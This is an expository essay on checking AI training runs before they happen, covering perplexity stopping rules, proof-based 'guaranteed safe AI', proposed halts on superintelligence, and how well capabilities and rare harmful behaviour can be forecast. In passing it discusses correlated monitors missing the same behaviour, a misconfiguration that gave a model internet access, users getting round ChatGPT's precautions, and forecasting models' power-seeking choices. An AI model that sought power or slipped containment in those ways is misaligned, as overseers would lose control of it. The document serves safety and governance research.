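During pretraining, a developer can measure log-perplexity on every checkpoint with little compute, because the model only has to process the test set, without generating text or using tools. That makes the measure well suited to a stopping rule. Before the run, an examiner can approve the limit, the test set, the measuring software and the halting procedure, but can't observe whether the run will reach the limit.

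The rule needs a margin because a model's error often falls quickly towards the end of pretraining, when developers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to the model. A checkpoint that scores 0.72 may therefore need only a short final phase, using little compute, to reach 0.70. To find out, the developer could copy the checkpoint, put the copy through that final phase and measure the result. But if the copy scored below the limit, the developer would already have built the model that the rule was meant to prevent. The rule would have to require an earlier halt or require the developer to delete the copy.

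A standard could forbid RL on any base model with a log-perplexity below 0.70 until the developer had met the monitorability test. An examiner can measure the base model's log-perplexity before the RL run begins, so this check would not need a forecast. It would also apply just before the model starts learning to act through tools, when monitoring becomes most important. It would not prevent anyone from pretraining such a model or stealing its weights.

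A log-perplexity limit on pretraining can be checked before training only by forecasting the final score. The developer would predict the score with a scaling law, and the examiner would compare the prediction with the limit. If the limit were 0.70 and the forecast were 0.73, plus or minus 0.02, the run could start, because even the low end of the forecast, 0.71, is above the limit. If the forecast were 0.71 with the same uncertainty, the low end would be 0.69, and the run could not start as planned. The reliability of the approval would depend on how often such forecasts are right.

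The examiner could then approve a smaller run. This would combine the two measures, since the developer could set a compute budget to match the limit and reserve the cluster only for as long as that budget allowed. If a new training method made the model improve faster than the scaling law predicted, the budget would be too large and the developer would have to rely on the stopping rule.

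## The view that training must wait for proof or scientific agreement

A developer who has forecast a log-perplexity of 0.73 and set a stopping rule still starts the run without knowing what the model will be able to do. Some people therefore think developers should not start a large run until someone has proved that the model will be safe, or until scientists broadly agree that it will be.

### Who has to show what

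The burden of proof matters most when nobody has a valid test of whether a training run is safe. If a regulator must show that a run is dangerous before stopping it, the regulator can't do that and the run goes ahead. The run can't start if the developer must first show that it is safe.

Supporters of waiting put the burden on the developer because some failures can't be undone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could probably survive most AI disasters, including large cyberattacks and economic upheaval. They make an exception for a system capable enough to disempower people permanently, because nobody could then correct the mistake. By contrast, people can end a delay whenever they decide it has gone on too long.

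Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI. They cite a 2023 survey at leading AI conferences in which 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. These estimates are opinions, and experts differ widely, but the argument depends only on the chance being well above what governments tolerate from technologies such as nuclear power.

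The history of bridge building shows why irreversibility matters here. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) reports that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. A better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. Engineers had time to develop that theory because each collapse did only local damage, and people could build a better bridge afterwards.

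The burden of proof can't apply to every run, since nobody can prove that even a student's small model is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues would place it on developers above certain levels of risk or capability. To apply it before training, a regulator would have to identify those runs by something known in advance, such as planned compute.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and 16 colleagues describe what a proof of safety might consist of, and call their approach guaranteed safe AI. The group includes Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers to warn of human extinction.

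They argue first that testing can find failures but can't establish that none remain. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, and users got round its precautions within a day of its release. Even a long record without failures is weaker evidence than it seems, because a car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37 per cent chance of driving a million miles without a failure. The record also applies only while road conditions stay the same, and they may change if other drivers become more aggressive around driverless cars.

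A guarantee in their sense has three components. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The verifier checks that the system meets the specification within that world model and produces a certificate that others can audit. In symbols, the certificate supports a claim of the form

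P(the system violates specification S | world model W) ≤ ε

For a training cluster, S might be "no data leaves except through the approved channel". W would describe the machines, their connections and the software that controls them, and ε would be the highest acceptable probability of a leak.

The strongest certificate is a formal proof that the system never violates S, whatever input it receives. A sound upper bound on the probability of a violation is weaker, and an estimate that approaches such a bound as the verifier uses more computing power is weaker still. Engineers can also combine bounds. If two barriers each fail once in 1,000 attempts, and fail independently, both fail once in a million. Independence is doubtful for AI, because two monitors built from the same model may miss the same behaviour.

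People can write the specification, the world model and the verifier before training, but they can't verify the trained model itself because its weights don't exist yet. However, the guarantee may cover a whole system, including the software and hardware around the AI, so developers can do more of the work in advance. For example, if each of the model's actions had to pass through a small program that blocked anything without a proof that it met the specification, engineers could verify that program before the run. The result would hold for whatever weights the run produced, as long as the model had no other way to act. Developers would then be approving the conditions of training, as OpenAI does, but with a proof instead of break-out attempts. The proof would offer no protection if someone stole the weights.

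### How far proofs reach

Researchers have proved properties of neural networks much smaller than frontier models. In 2017, a Stanford University group that included Clark Barrett, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, examined 45 experimental networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. For most of them, the group proved that if another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, the network would never indicate that the way was clear.

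Each network had 300 internal units and roughly 13,000 parameters. Llama 3.1 405B has about 30 million times as many parameters. The difficulty of verification can grow much faster than the parameter count. Each unit is either on or off for a given input, so 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, and the verifier has to rule out nearly all of them without checking them one by one. Later tools can verify properties of networks with millions of parameters, but mostly narrow ones, such as whether an image classifier keeps its answer when a few pixels change slightly. No developer appears to have published a guarantee of this kind for a frontier model.

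Supporters can reply that the AI could write an ordinary program for the task, together with a proof that the program is safe, so nobody would need to verify the weights. A simple checker could confirm the proof. Checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one, and AI models have become good at mathematics. This is a promising answer to the problem of size, but people would still have to judge whether the specification and the world model were right.

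The specification is hard to write whenever the harm occurs in the physical world. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of requiring that an AI never take an action that may plausibly harm a human. They concede that neither harm nor causation is easy to define formally, although theoretical proposals exist. Surgery shows the difficulty with harm, since the incision injures the patient but withholding the operation does too. The collision networks avoided the problem because a few numbers, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, described the whole situation. Nobody has a comparable description of a model talking a laboratory worker into a dangerous experiment.

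Developers can choose a narrower specification, such as the one about data leaving the cluster, but the proof then depends on the world model. Suppose OpenAI had proved that its cluster was sealed, using a world model in which every DNS setting was correct. The proof would still have been valid on 20 September, when a wrong setting gave a model internet access, because it would have been about the network in the world model, which differed from the real one.

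Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate this. They ask that the world model cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of overestimating danger. A cautious engineer would therefore treat any DNS setting as possibly wrong, find that the proof failed, and remove the connection, so the proof would have improved the design. But the more things the engineer assumes can go wrong, the less the AI is allowed to do. For an AI that advises millions of people, cautious assumptions about what readers might do with its advice would rule out almost any useful answer.

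### Four conditions for going ahead

People who ask for agreement instead of proof avoid these formal problems, but they have to specify whose agreement counts and what it should be based on.

| Proposal | What would stop | Condition for going ahead | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, for at least six months | Shared safety protocols that make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" | Independent experts audit the protocols |
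| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus and strong public buy-in | Nobody named |
| MIRI draft treaty, November 2025 | Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP | Suggested: a record of solved alignment problems, consensus on methods, controls on misuse and a monitored global project | A council, at first of the United States and China |
| Sanders and Casar bill, September 2026 | Superintelligence permanently, other advanced AI temporarily | None for superintelligence; for other advanced AI, a working regulator with rules | A new federal department |

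The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit, organised the 2023 letter. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed it, including Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office. The signatories called on governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if the laboratories refused to pause. No major laboratory paused.

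A six-month period is easy to verify, but "at least" leaves the end date open. "Beyond a reasonable doubt" comes from criminal trials, where a judge or jury decides which doubts are reasonable. The letter gave independent experts a similar role but didn't specify who would appoint them. An examiner also couldn't have determined before a run whether the new system would be more powerful than GPT-4, except by assuming that a larger run produces a more powerful model.

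FLI's next attempt, shared by plex (2025) in *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025, is a single sentence calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. The prohibition would last until the public strongly supported going ahead and scientists broadly agreed that developers would do so "safely and controllably". The accompanying texts define superintelligence differently. FLI's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. The introduction to the statement, quoted by thezvi in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, refers to "essentially all" cognitive tasks. An AI that outperformed all humans at two-thirds of these tasks would meet the first definition but not the second.

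A standards body could try to measure consensus by surveying a fixed panel each year and lifting the prohibition once, say, 90 per cent of members put the chance of catastrophe below an agreed figure. The result would depend heavily on who sat on the panel, because the people who know most about frontier models often work for the companies that want to train them. Members would also need evidence for their answers. If they had only tests of weaker models and their own judgement, the survey would measure how confident they were in extrapolating from those models to stronger ones.

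Hardin reports that 64 per cent of Americans in an FLI poll thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. A commenter on plex's post describes this group as wanting to wait until it is "proven". Respondents probably didn't distinguish between proof and agreement, but a committee drafting a standard would have to.

The signatories disagree about what they signed. Russell said, "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense," and described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, said that experts want to ban superintelligence.

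MIRI's draft treaty is the most specific of the four about what must stop. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 38 times the upper limit. An examiner can compare a planned run with these limits before it starts, without forecasting anything about the model. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows what scale is dangerous. They also want to stop before a dangerous model exists, because after that governments would have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains one. Better methods would gradually make the limits too loose, so the treaty would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence.

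The treaty is much vaguer about when the halt would end. Scher and colleagues say the conditions in the table "may" apply, and world leaders could add others, such as dealing with unemployment or concentrated power. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Either government could presumably keep the halt going for strategic reasons even if its scientists were satisfied. Both could also end it early. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

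Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their bill on 23 September 2026. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could have argued that models already on sale met that definition. The press release for the introduction, which Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reproduces, defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance across most domains or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. Both definitions describe a finished system, so an examiner would need a forecast to apply either one to a planned run.

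The temporary pause would end when the new department had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Officials could meet those conditions while scientists still disagreed about whether the models were safe. Sanders says the country's most knowledgeable scientists would develop the rules, but the early summary gives the department's scientific board only an advisory role. After the pause, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

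The bill is unlikely to become law soon. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that President Trump has said, "We will only encourage superintelligence." Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November, but overriding a veto takes 290 and 67.

### A condition that no evidence could meet

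A requirement to wait for evidence may amount to a permanent ban if the evidence can't exist. Bengio's comment on the 2025 statement, as quoted by Hardin, comes close to such a requirement. He wants science to find a way to build AI that is "fundamentally incapable of harming people", even when someone deliberately misuses it. No useful system could meet that standard if it were taken literally. For example, a model that can find software flaws for owners to repair can also find them for attackers. Bengio may have meant something less absolute, but a standard would have to be worded less absolutely.

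Scher and colleagues at MIRI suggest conditions that include years of success at solving alignment problems. Under their treaty, researchers would get that experience on existing models and small new ones. But Scher and colleagues also expect much harder alignment problems to appear only at advanced levels of capability, where people could not recover from a failure. If so, even an excellent record with weaker models would not show that the methods work on advanced ones.

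Their best answer is probably the fourth condition in their list, a globally monitored project that proceeds with due caution. Such a project could raise capability in small steps and check at each one whether its methods still worked. That makes the condition achievable, but the project would still have to accept some extrapolation. The risk per step would presumably be lower than today, because no competitor would be pressuring it to move faster.

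Scher and colleagues expect that a halt could last decades. They don't regard this as an objection, because the purpose of their treaty is to prevent superintelligence until the science exists. They argue that governments should prepare for a long halt because experts disagree about how hard alignment is, and leaders can shorten the halt if the problem turns out to be easier. A five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

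Others hope for a shorter wait because AI could do the alignment research itself. Scher and colleagues doubt this, because early systems may not be good enough to solve the problem quickly and more capable ones would be riskier to build. Before relying on the results, people would also have to establish that the AI was aligned, or at least that they could get honest work out of it.

Whether such a condition is reasonable depends partly on whether its supporters can say what evidence would satisfy them. MIRI's list is a start, though it has no numbers. Sanders and Casar set no condition for lifting their ban on superintelligence, which they call permanent. A permanent ban is at least clear to developers, and a later Congress could still repeal it.

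### The case against a halt

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pausing made little sense in 2023 because developers could not have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compares studying alignment in them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk.

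This is a good criticism of the 2023 letter, but it weakens the case against halting now. If researchers can learn so much from current models, they would still have plenty to study if developers stopped training larger ones. Amodei therefore needs other reasons to continue, and he gives three in his November essay: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and safe development is possible.

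Delaying AI would also delay its benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right about the timescale, many people would die during a halt of several decades who could have been cured, and those deaths are irreversible too. Supporters of a halt can answer that extinction would also prevent everyone in later generations from being cured, but they can't ignore the deaths that waiting would cause.

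Amodei's argument about authoritarian states applies mainly to a halt by one country or a few. Scher and colleagues agree that an American pause alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, which is why they want a global treaty. Amodei doubts that anyone could persuade authoritarian governments to stop, because AI has economic and military value and there is no way to enforce a deal. But in February he said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too, according to Bernie Sanders's Senate office. In January, Hassabis had said something similar about a pause.

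A global halt could also cause permanent harm. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* warns that many versions of international restraint would concentrate power and centralise AI development. Governments that controlled all large computing clusters might never give up that control. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty creates some risk of authoritarian rule, but consider the present course worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. Since both a halt and continued development could cause irreversible harm, irreversibility alone can't settle who should bear the burden of proof.

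Amodei has at times placed the burden of proof on opponents of AI development instead. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) complains that some of the loudest voices in 2023 and 2024 demanded extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. People who want to close an industry should give the public reasons. But if nobody has a valid test, requiring opponents to prove danger lets training proceed by default, just as requiring developers to prove safety blocks it.

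His later proposals would put more of the burden on developers by requiring evidence of specific safety properties at each capability threshold, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*. Westover's objection to safety cases applies here too. Common Dreams reports that Westover and Nathan Sheffield, a colleague at the AI Futures Project, argue that nobody can reliably determine a model's future dangers.

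If Westover and Sheffield are right about the evidence, a strict examiner applying Amodei's rule would have to stop every model at the first threshold, and Amodei's checkpoints would amount to the halt he rejects. He evidently expects that developers can produce the evidence.

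## How well capabilities can be forecast before training

If a developer had to produce that evidence before a training run, everything in it about the new model would be a forecast. Developers usually make such a forecast in two steps. They predict the model's loss (the common name for log-perplexity) from the training plan, and then predict its capabilities from the loss.

Before a training run, an examiner might want to know what the model's loss will be, how it will score on an existing test, or whether it will have some ability or disposition that nobody has a test for. Developers can forecast loss far better than test scores, and nobody can check a forecast about an ability or disposition without a test for it. Many published forecasts rely on results from the early part of the run they predict, so they can help a developer decide whether to continue the run but not whether to start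 it.

### From the plan to the loss

To forecast loss, developers train a series of small models, record the final loss of each, fit a curve and extend it to the planned size. The best-known curve comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models at DeepMind:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. A/Nᵃ and B/Dᵇ are the extra loss due to the model's limited size and its limited training data, respectively. The researchers estimate E, A, B and the exponents a and b from the trial models.

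They published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. They then trained a larger model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. For that plan the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28
≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163
≈ 1.94

An examiner can do this calculation from the plan alone, and can see what a change of plan would do. Twice as much text would lower the forecast by about 0.03, and twice as many parameters would lower it by about 0.02. (The 1.94 isn't comparable with the scores that OpenAI published for its own models, which come from different text.)

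The planned compute alone is enough for a rough forecast. The derivation in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio of tokens to parameters barely changes with the compute budget, because the scaling exponents a and b are close. The best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, though developers often use more. For example, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on nearly 40 tokens per parameter.

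The published constants were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of the dots in a chart, then refitted the curve. Their fit predicts a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla instead of 1.94. The original fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 added to the error. Hoffmann and colleagues also reported a very narrow range for how fast model size should grow with compute. A range that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, and they probably had fewer than 500.

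The difference of 0.03 or 0.04 grows as the forecast extends further. For a planned training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's, the original constants give a loss of 1.82 and the corrected ones give 1.89. An error that large would make a limit set to the second decimal place useless.

A careful developer can do better by training many small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted a scaling law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million. The result depended mostly on how thoroughly they tuned the hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training, such as how strongly each batch of text changes the model. They found no reliable law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size. With 64 combinations they could see a law, but it extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256.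 They still warn that extrapolating the loss compounds small errors.

An examiner would therefore need the records of the trial runs as well as the final curve. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that researchers often leave out details that others would need to reproduce a fit. It also concluded that no known procedure guarantees a good fit. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that a fit to their smallest models gave a different best model size than a fit to their larger ones.

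### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss on the company's internal code from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. At that ratio, a developer planning a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need no trial run larger than 10²² FLOP. The report's chart shows GPT-4 almost exactly on the predicted curve, but OpenAI gave no figure for the error.

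OpenAI made this prediction shortly after the run started, so it wasn't strictly a forecast made before training. But the prediction used no results from the run, so the company could have made it before the run began.

OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming exercises, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The report shows the result for the third-easiest group, for which the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI says its predictions for the other five groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

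OpenAI's method works only on problems that every model in the series solves at least once, given enough attempts, because otherwise there is no success rate to plot. It therefore can't cover problems that only the largest model can solve, which a safety examiner would care about most.

Extrapolating from smaller models would have failed on another task, Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether someone was right to take a bet, given the odds at the time. In the worked examples, good bets win and bad bets lose. In the question itself, a good bet loses or a bad one wins, so a model that has learned to judge by the outcome answers incorrectly. Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, so anyone extending the trend would have forecast a further decline, but GPT-4 reversed it.

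OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before large training runs, and hoped the rest of the field would do the same. Judging by Pachocki's essay, the method never covered the most important capabilities.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

The problem seen with Hindsight Neglect may be common. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On tasks that test these abilities, models do no better than guessing up to a certain size and then improve quickly. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) lists multi-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian among Wei and colleagues' examples. It also cites a 2022 warning from Ganguli and colleagues that dangerous abilities might appear just as suddenly.

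Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that researchers often create the jump by the way they keep score. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the argument: accuracy jumps, while the probability that the model gives to the correct tokens improves smoothly. Suppose that a sum has a ten-digit answer and a model is equally likely to get each digit right. (The numbers are illustrative.)

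| Chance of getting each digit right | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting all ten right | 0.1% | 3% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

If evaluators mark only whole answers, the score barely rises until the model gets about 80 per cent of the digits right, and then it climbs steeply. Marking individual digits shows steady progress, which evaluators could have used to forecast the climb.

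This helps forecasters if they can divide a dangerous task into parts that can be scored separately, like the digits of an answer. But the harm may depend on completing the whole task. A ten-step break-in fails if any step fails, so the steep curve for whole-task success is the relevant one for predicting harm. To forecast it, the forecaster has to identify the steps, measure the success rate on each, and multiply the rates.

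Du and colleagues (2024) gave a different account. They compared models by loss instead of size and found that, on some tasks, performance stays at the level of guessing until the loss falls below a particular value, even with smooth scoring. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites this work among several papers in which models with the same loss tended to perform alike, whatever their size.

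If Du and colleagues are right, a developer can forecast whether a model will have an ability by comparing its predicted loss with the loss at which that ability appears. But someone has to train a model past that threshold to discover it. A company well behind the frontier can use other developers' results, but the leading company has no such results for abilities that no model has yet shown.

Newer studies suggest that scoring doesn't explain every jump. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) tracks a smooth measure during training, the probability that a model gives to the right answer. This probability stays very small and then leaps between one checkpoint and the next. The researchers traced the leap to the model's attention patterns, which determine the earlier words it draws on. When they copied the later patterns into the earlier checkpoint,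 it performed as well as the later one.

Chance also affects which abilities a model gains. Every training run starts from random numbers, and *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many models of each size on addition, varying only those numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some models good at sums longer than those in their training and others poor at them. Depending on which runs the researchers picked, performance rose with model size either smoothly or in a sudden jump. A developer should therefore train several models at each small size, since a single one may be unlucky. The frontier run happens only once, so even a perfect method could give only a probability that the model will gain an ability of this kind.

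*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) claims to forecast capability emergence in individual training runs and reports a preregistered test. Such a forecast presumably needs some data from the run itself, so it would be more useful for a stopping rule than for approving a run before it starts.

### Scores on existing tests

Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores on only 18 of them (39 per cent) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped, varied too much to interpret, or showed no trend.

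Small changes in the set-up could also change the trend. On a test of common-sense questions, one research group's models followed a clean scaling law, while another group's models got better and then worse. The two groups trained on some of the same text but differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Lourie, Hu and Cho relied on data from two projects with fairly small models, and they acknowledge that better techniques may overcome the problem.

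Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast because they also depend on the probability that models put on the wrong options, according to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), a later paper by Schaeffer and others. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 40 per cent gets the question right if the three wrong answers get 20 per cent each, but gets it wrong if one of them gets 50. A forecaster who predicts only the 40 per cent can't tell which will happen.

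Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) are more optimistic in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They propose fitting a curve directly from training compute to accuracy, without predicting the loss first. This extrapolated better than the two-step method, which predicts accuracy from a predicted loss and so carries over any error in the loss. Their models had up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion training tokens, or at most 3.6 × 10²² FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute for Llama 3.1 405B. The simplest version of their law also holds the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, and they tested popular benchmarks, on which scores may be easier to predict than on tests of dangerous skills.

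*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), which trains a neural network to forecast accuracy, reports the smallest error in recent work. Across 66 tasks, the network's predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for a conventional curve. It also worked on model families it was not trained on. But it extends a series of accuracy scores already observed during training, so it can't forecast a pretraining run that hasn't begun. The average may also hide a large error on an individual task.

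Results are even harder to forecast on tests that every small model fails, because scores that are all zero show no trend. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes giving models hints of varying size, so that weaker models sometimes succeed, and then fitting one curve to both the model's ability and the amount of help. For a long hacking task, the hint could be the first part of a successful attempt. This would let a developer measure progress towards an ability that no model yet has unaided, provided that a person or another model has already done the task. So far the researchers have tested the method on single questions rather than long tasks, and they had few public model families to test it on. Long tasks are also expensive, at roughly $3,000 to $5,000 for a single attempt on AISI's simulated network.

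Forecasts tend to be worst at the frontier. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests several ways of predicting a new model's capability from a set of reference models. All but one became less accurate the more capable the new model was than the strongest reference model. The exception was pairwise judging, in which a judge compares two models' answers. It requires answers from the new model, so it cannot be used before training.

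People forecasting without a formula have also been wrong. In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters predicted the best score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. On average they expected 63.4 per cent by June 2023, but the language model Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent in March 2022.

### Reinforcement learning runs

Most research on forecasting capabilities concerns pretraining, although much of the recent progress has come from later training. A developer planning an RL run has the advantage that the starting model already exists, but researchers have had much less practice forecasting the results of RL than those of pretraining.

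Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, carried out the first large study, using more than 400,000 hours of computing on graphics processors (GPU-hours). They describe the model's success rate R after an amount of compute C with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (K − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ˢ)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, and K is the ceiling it would approach with unlimited compute. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and s sets how steep the curve is.

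In the largest test, researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and the rest of the run followed it closely. For a larger model, they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours, and it closely matched the results up to 45,000. When they repeated a shorter run three times, the estimated ceiling varied by about two percentage points.

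These are good results, but an S-shaped curve flattens, so most of the gain may lie in the part that the forecaster has already seen. Suppose that s is 2, about what Khatri and colleagues found for their preferred method, and that M is a tenth of the planned compute. The model then makes 96 per cent of its possible gain by halfway through the run and 99 per cent by the end, so a forecast of the second half has little room to go wrong.

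The forecasts also cover only a two- to threefold increase in compute. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI's RL compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3. Forecasts with such a limited range wouldn't extend from one model generation to the next. The researchers describe a scaling law that also covers pretraining compute, model size and RL data as a natural next step.

Khatri and colleagues measured success mainly on 1,000 problems held back from the training set. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests forecasts on other kinds of task. The study trained one model on mathematics and another on mathematics and code, fitted curves to the results up to step 200, then continued training to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. Mathematics scores followed the forecasts, but the forecasts for coding and planning were less reliable.

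They also tried two kinds of curve, one that keeps rising and one that levels off. The two looked alike over the first 200 steps. After that, the mathematics run followed the rising curve more closely, while the mixed run levelled off. A developer choosing at step 200 would have had no good reason to pick the right curve for each run.

Capabilities gained through reinforcement learning (RL) may be hard to forecast in general. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fitted accurate laws in a game called Craftax, but found that no single simple law held throughout training. It argues that scaling laws don't exist for arbitrary RL environments. Unlike in pretraining, where the text is fixed, the model's actions in RL determine what it sees next, so the data change as it learns.

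The most useful finding for a check before training comes from *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which reports that a base model's loss strongly predicts its performance after a given amount of RL compute. The relationship was closer at higher amounts of RL compute than before RL began. In principle, a developer could use the training plan to forecast the loss, then use the loss to forecast performance after RL. This would work only if somebody had already used the same RL method and tasks on earlier models.

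### Rare behaviour

A model that misbehaves once in 100,000 attempts will probably show no misbehavior in a test of 1,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a way to predict the risk across many attempts from a smaller test. They estimate how likely each request is to produce a harmful answer, either by repeating it many times or by calculating the probability directly. Most requests have a tiny probability of producing one, and the danger comes from the few with the highest probabilities.

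In an invented example, the worst of 100 requests succeeds once in 10⁴ attempts, and the worst of 1,000 succeeds once in 10³. The exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3. Under the method's assumption, it falls by a quarter again with every tenfold increase in requests, to 2.25 for 10,000 requests and about 1.7 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 requests would then succeed about once in 50 attempts.

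Jones and colleagues tested this with simulated requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86 per cent of the misuse forecasts. Across all the combinations they tried, including smaller samples, the figure was 72 per cent. The average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

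For misaligned actions, such as choosing an option that gives the model more power, forecasts of the highest probability of the action on any prompt were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 in the harder cases, where no prompt in the small test had made the misaligned choice more likely than the alternative. The questions were artificial and had only two answers, so a real agent with tools may be much harder to predict.

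The forecast also assumes that later requests resemble those in the test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) constructs cases in which a rare, risky kind of task is usually missing from the sample but turns up later, and finds that the forecasts come out too low. The paper proposes training the model so that its failures become easier to forecast.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) presents a way to estimate the probability of harmful answers with fewer samples. The researchers alter the model to make it less safe, count the harmful answers, and correct for how much more likely the alteration made them. With 500 samples, they can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need 10,000 attempts on average to produce one harmful answer at that rate.

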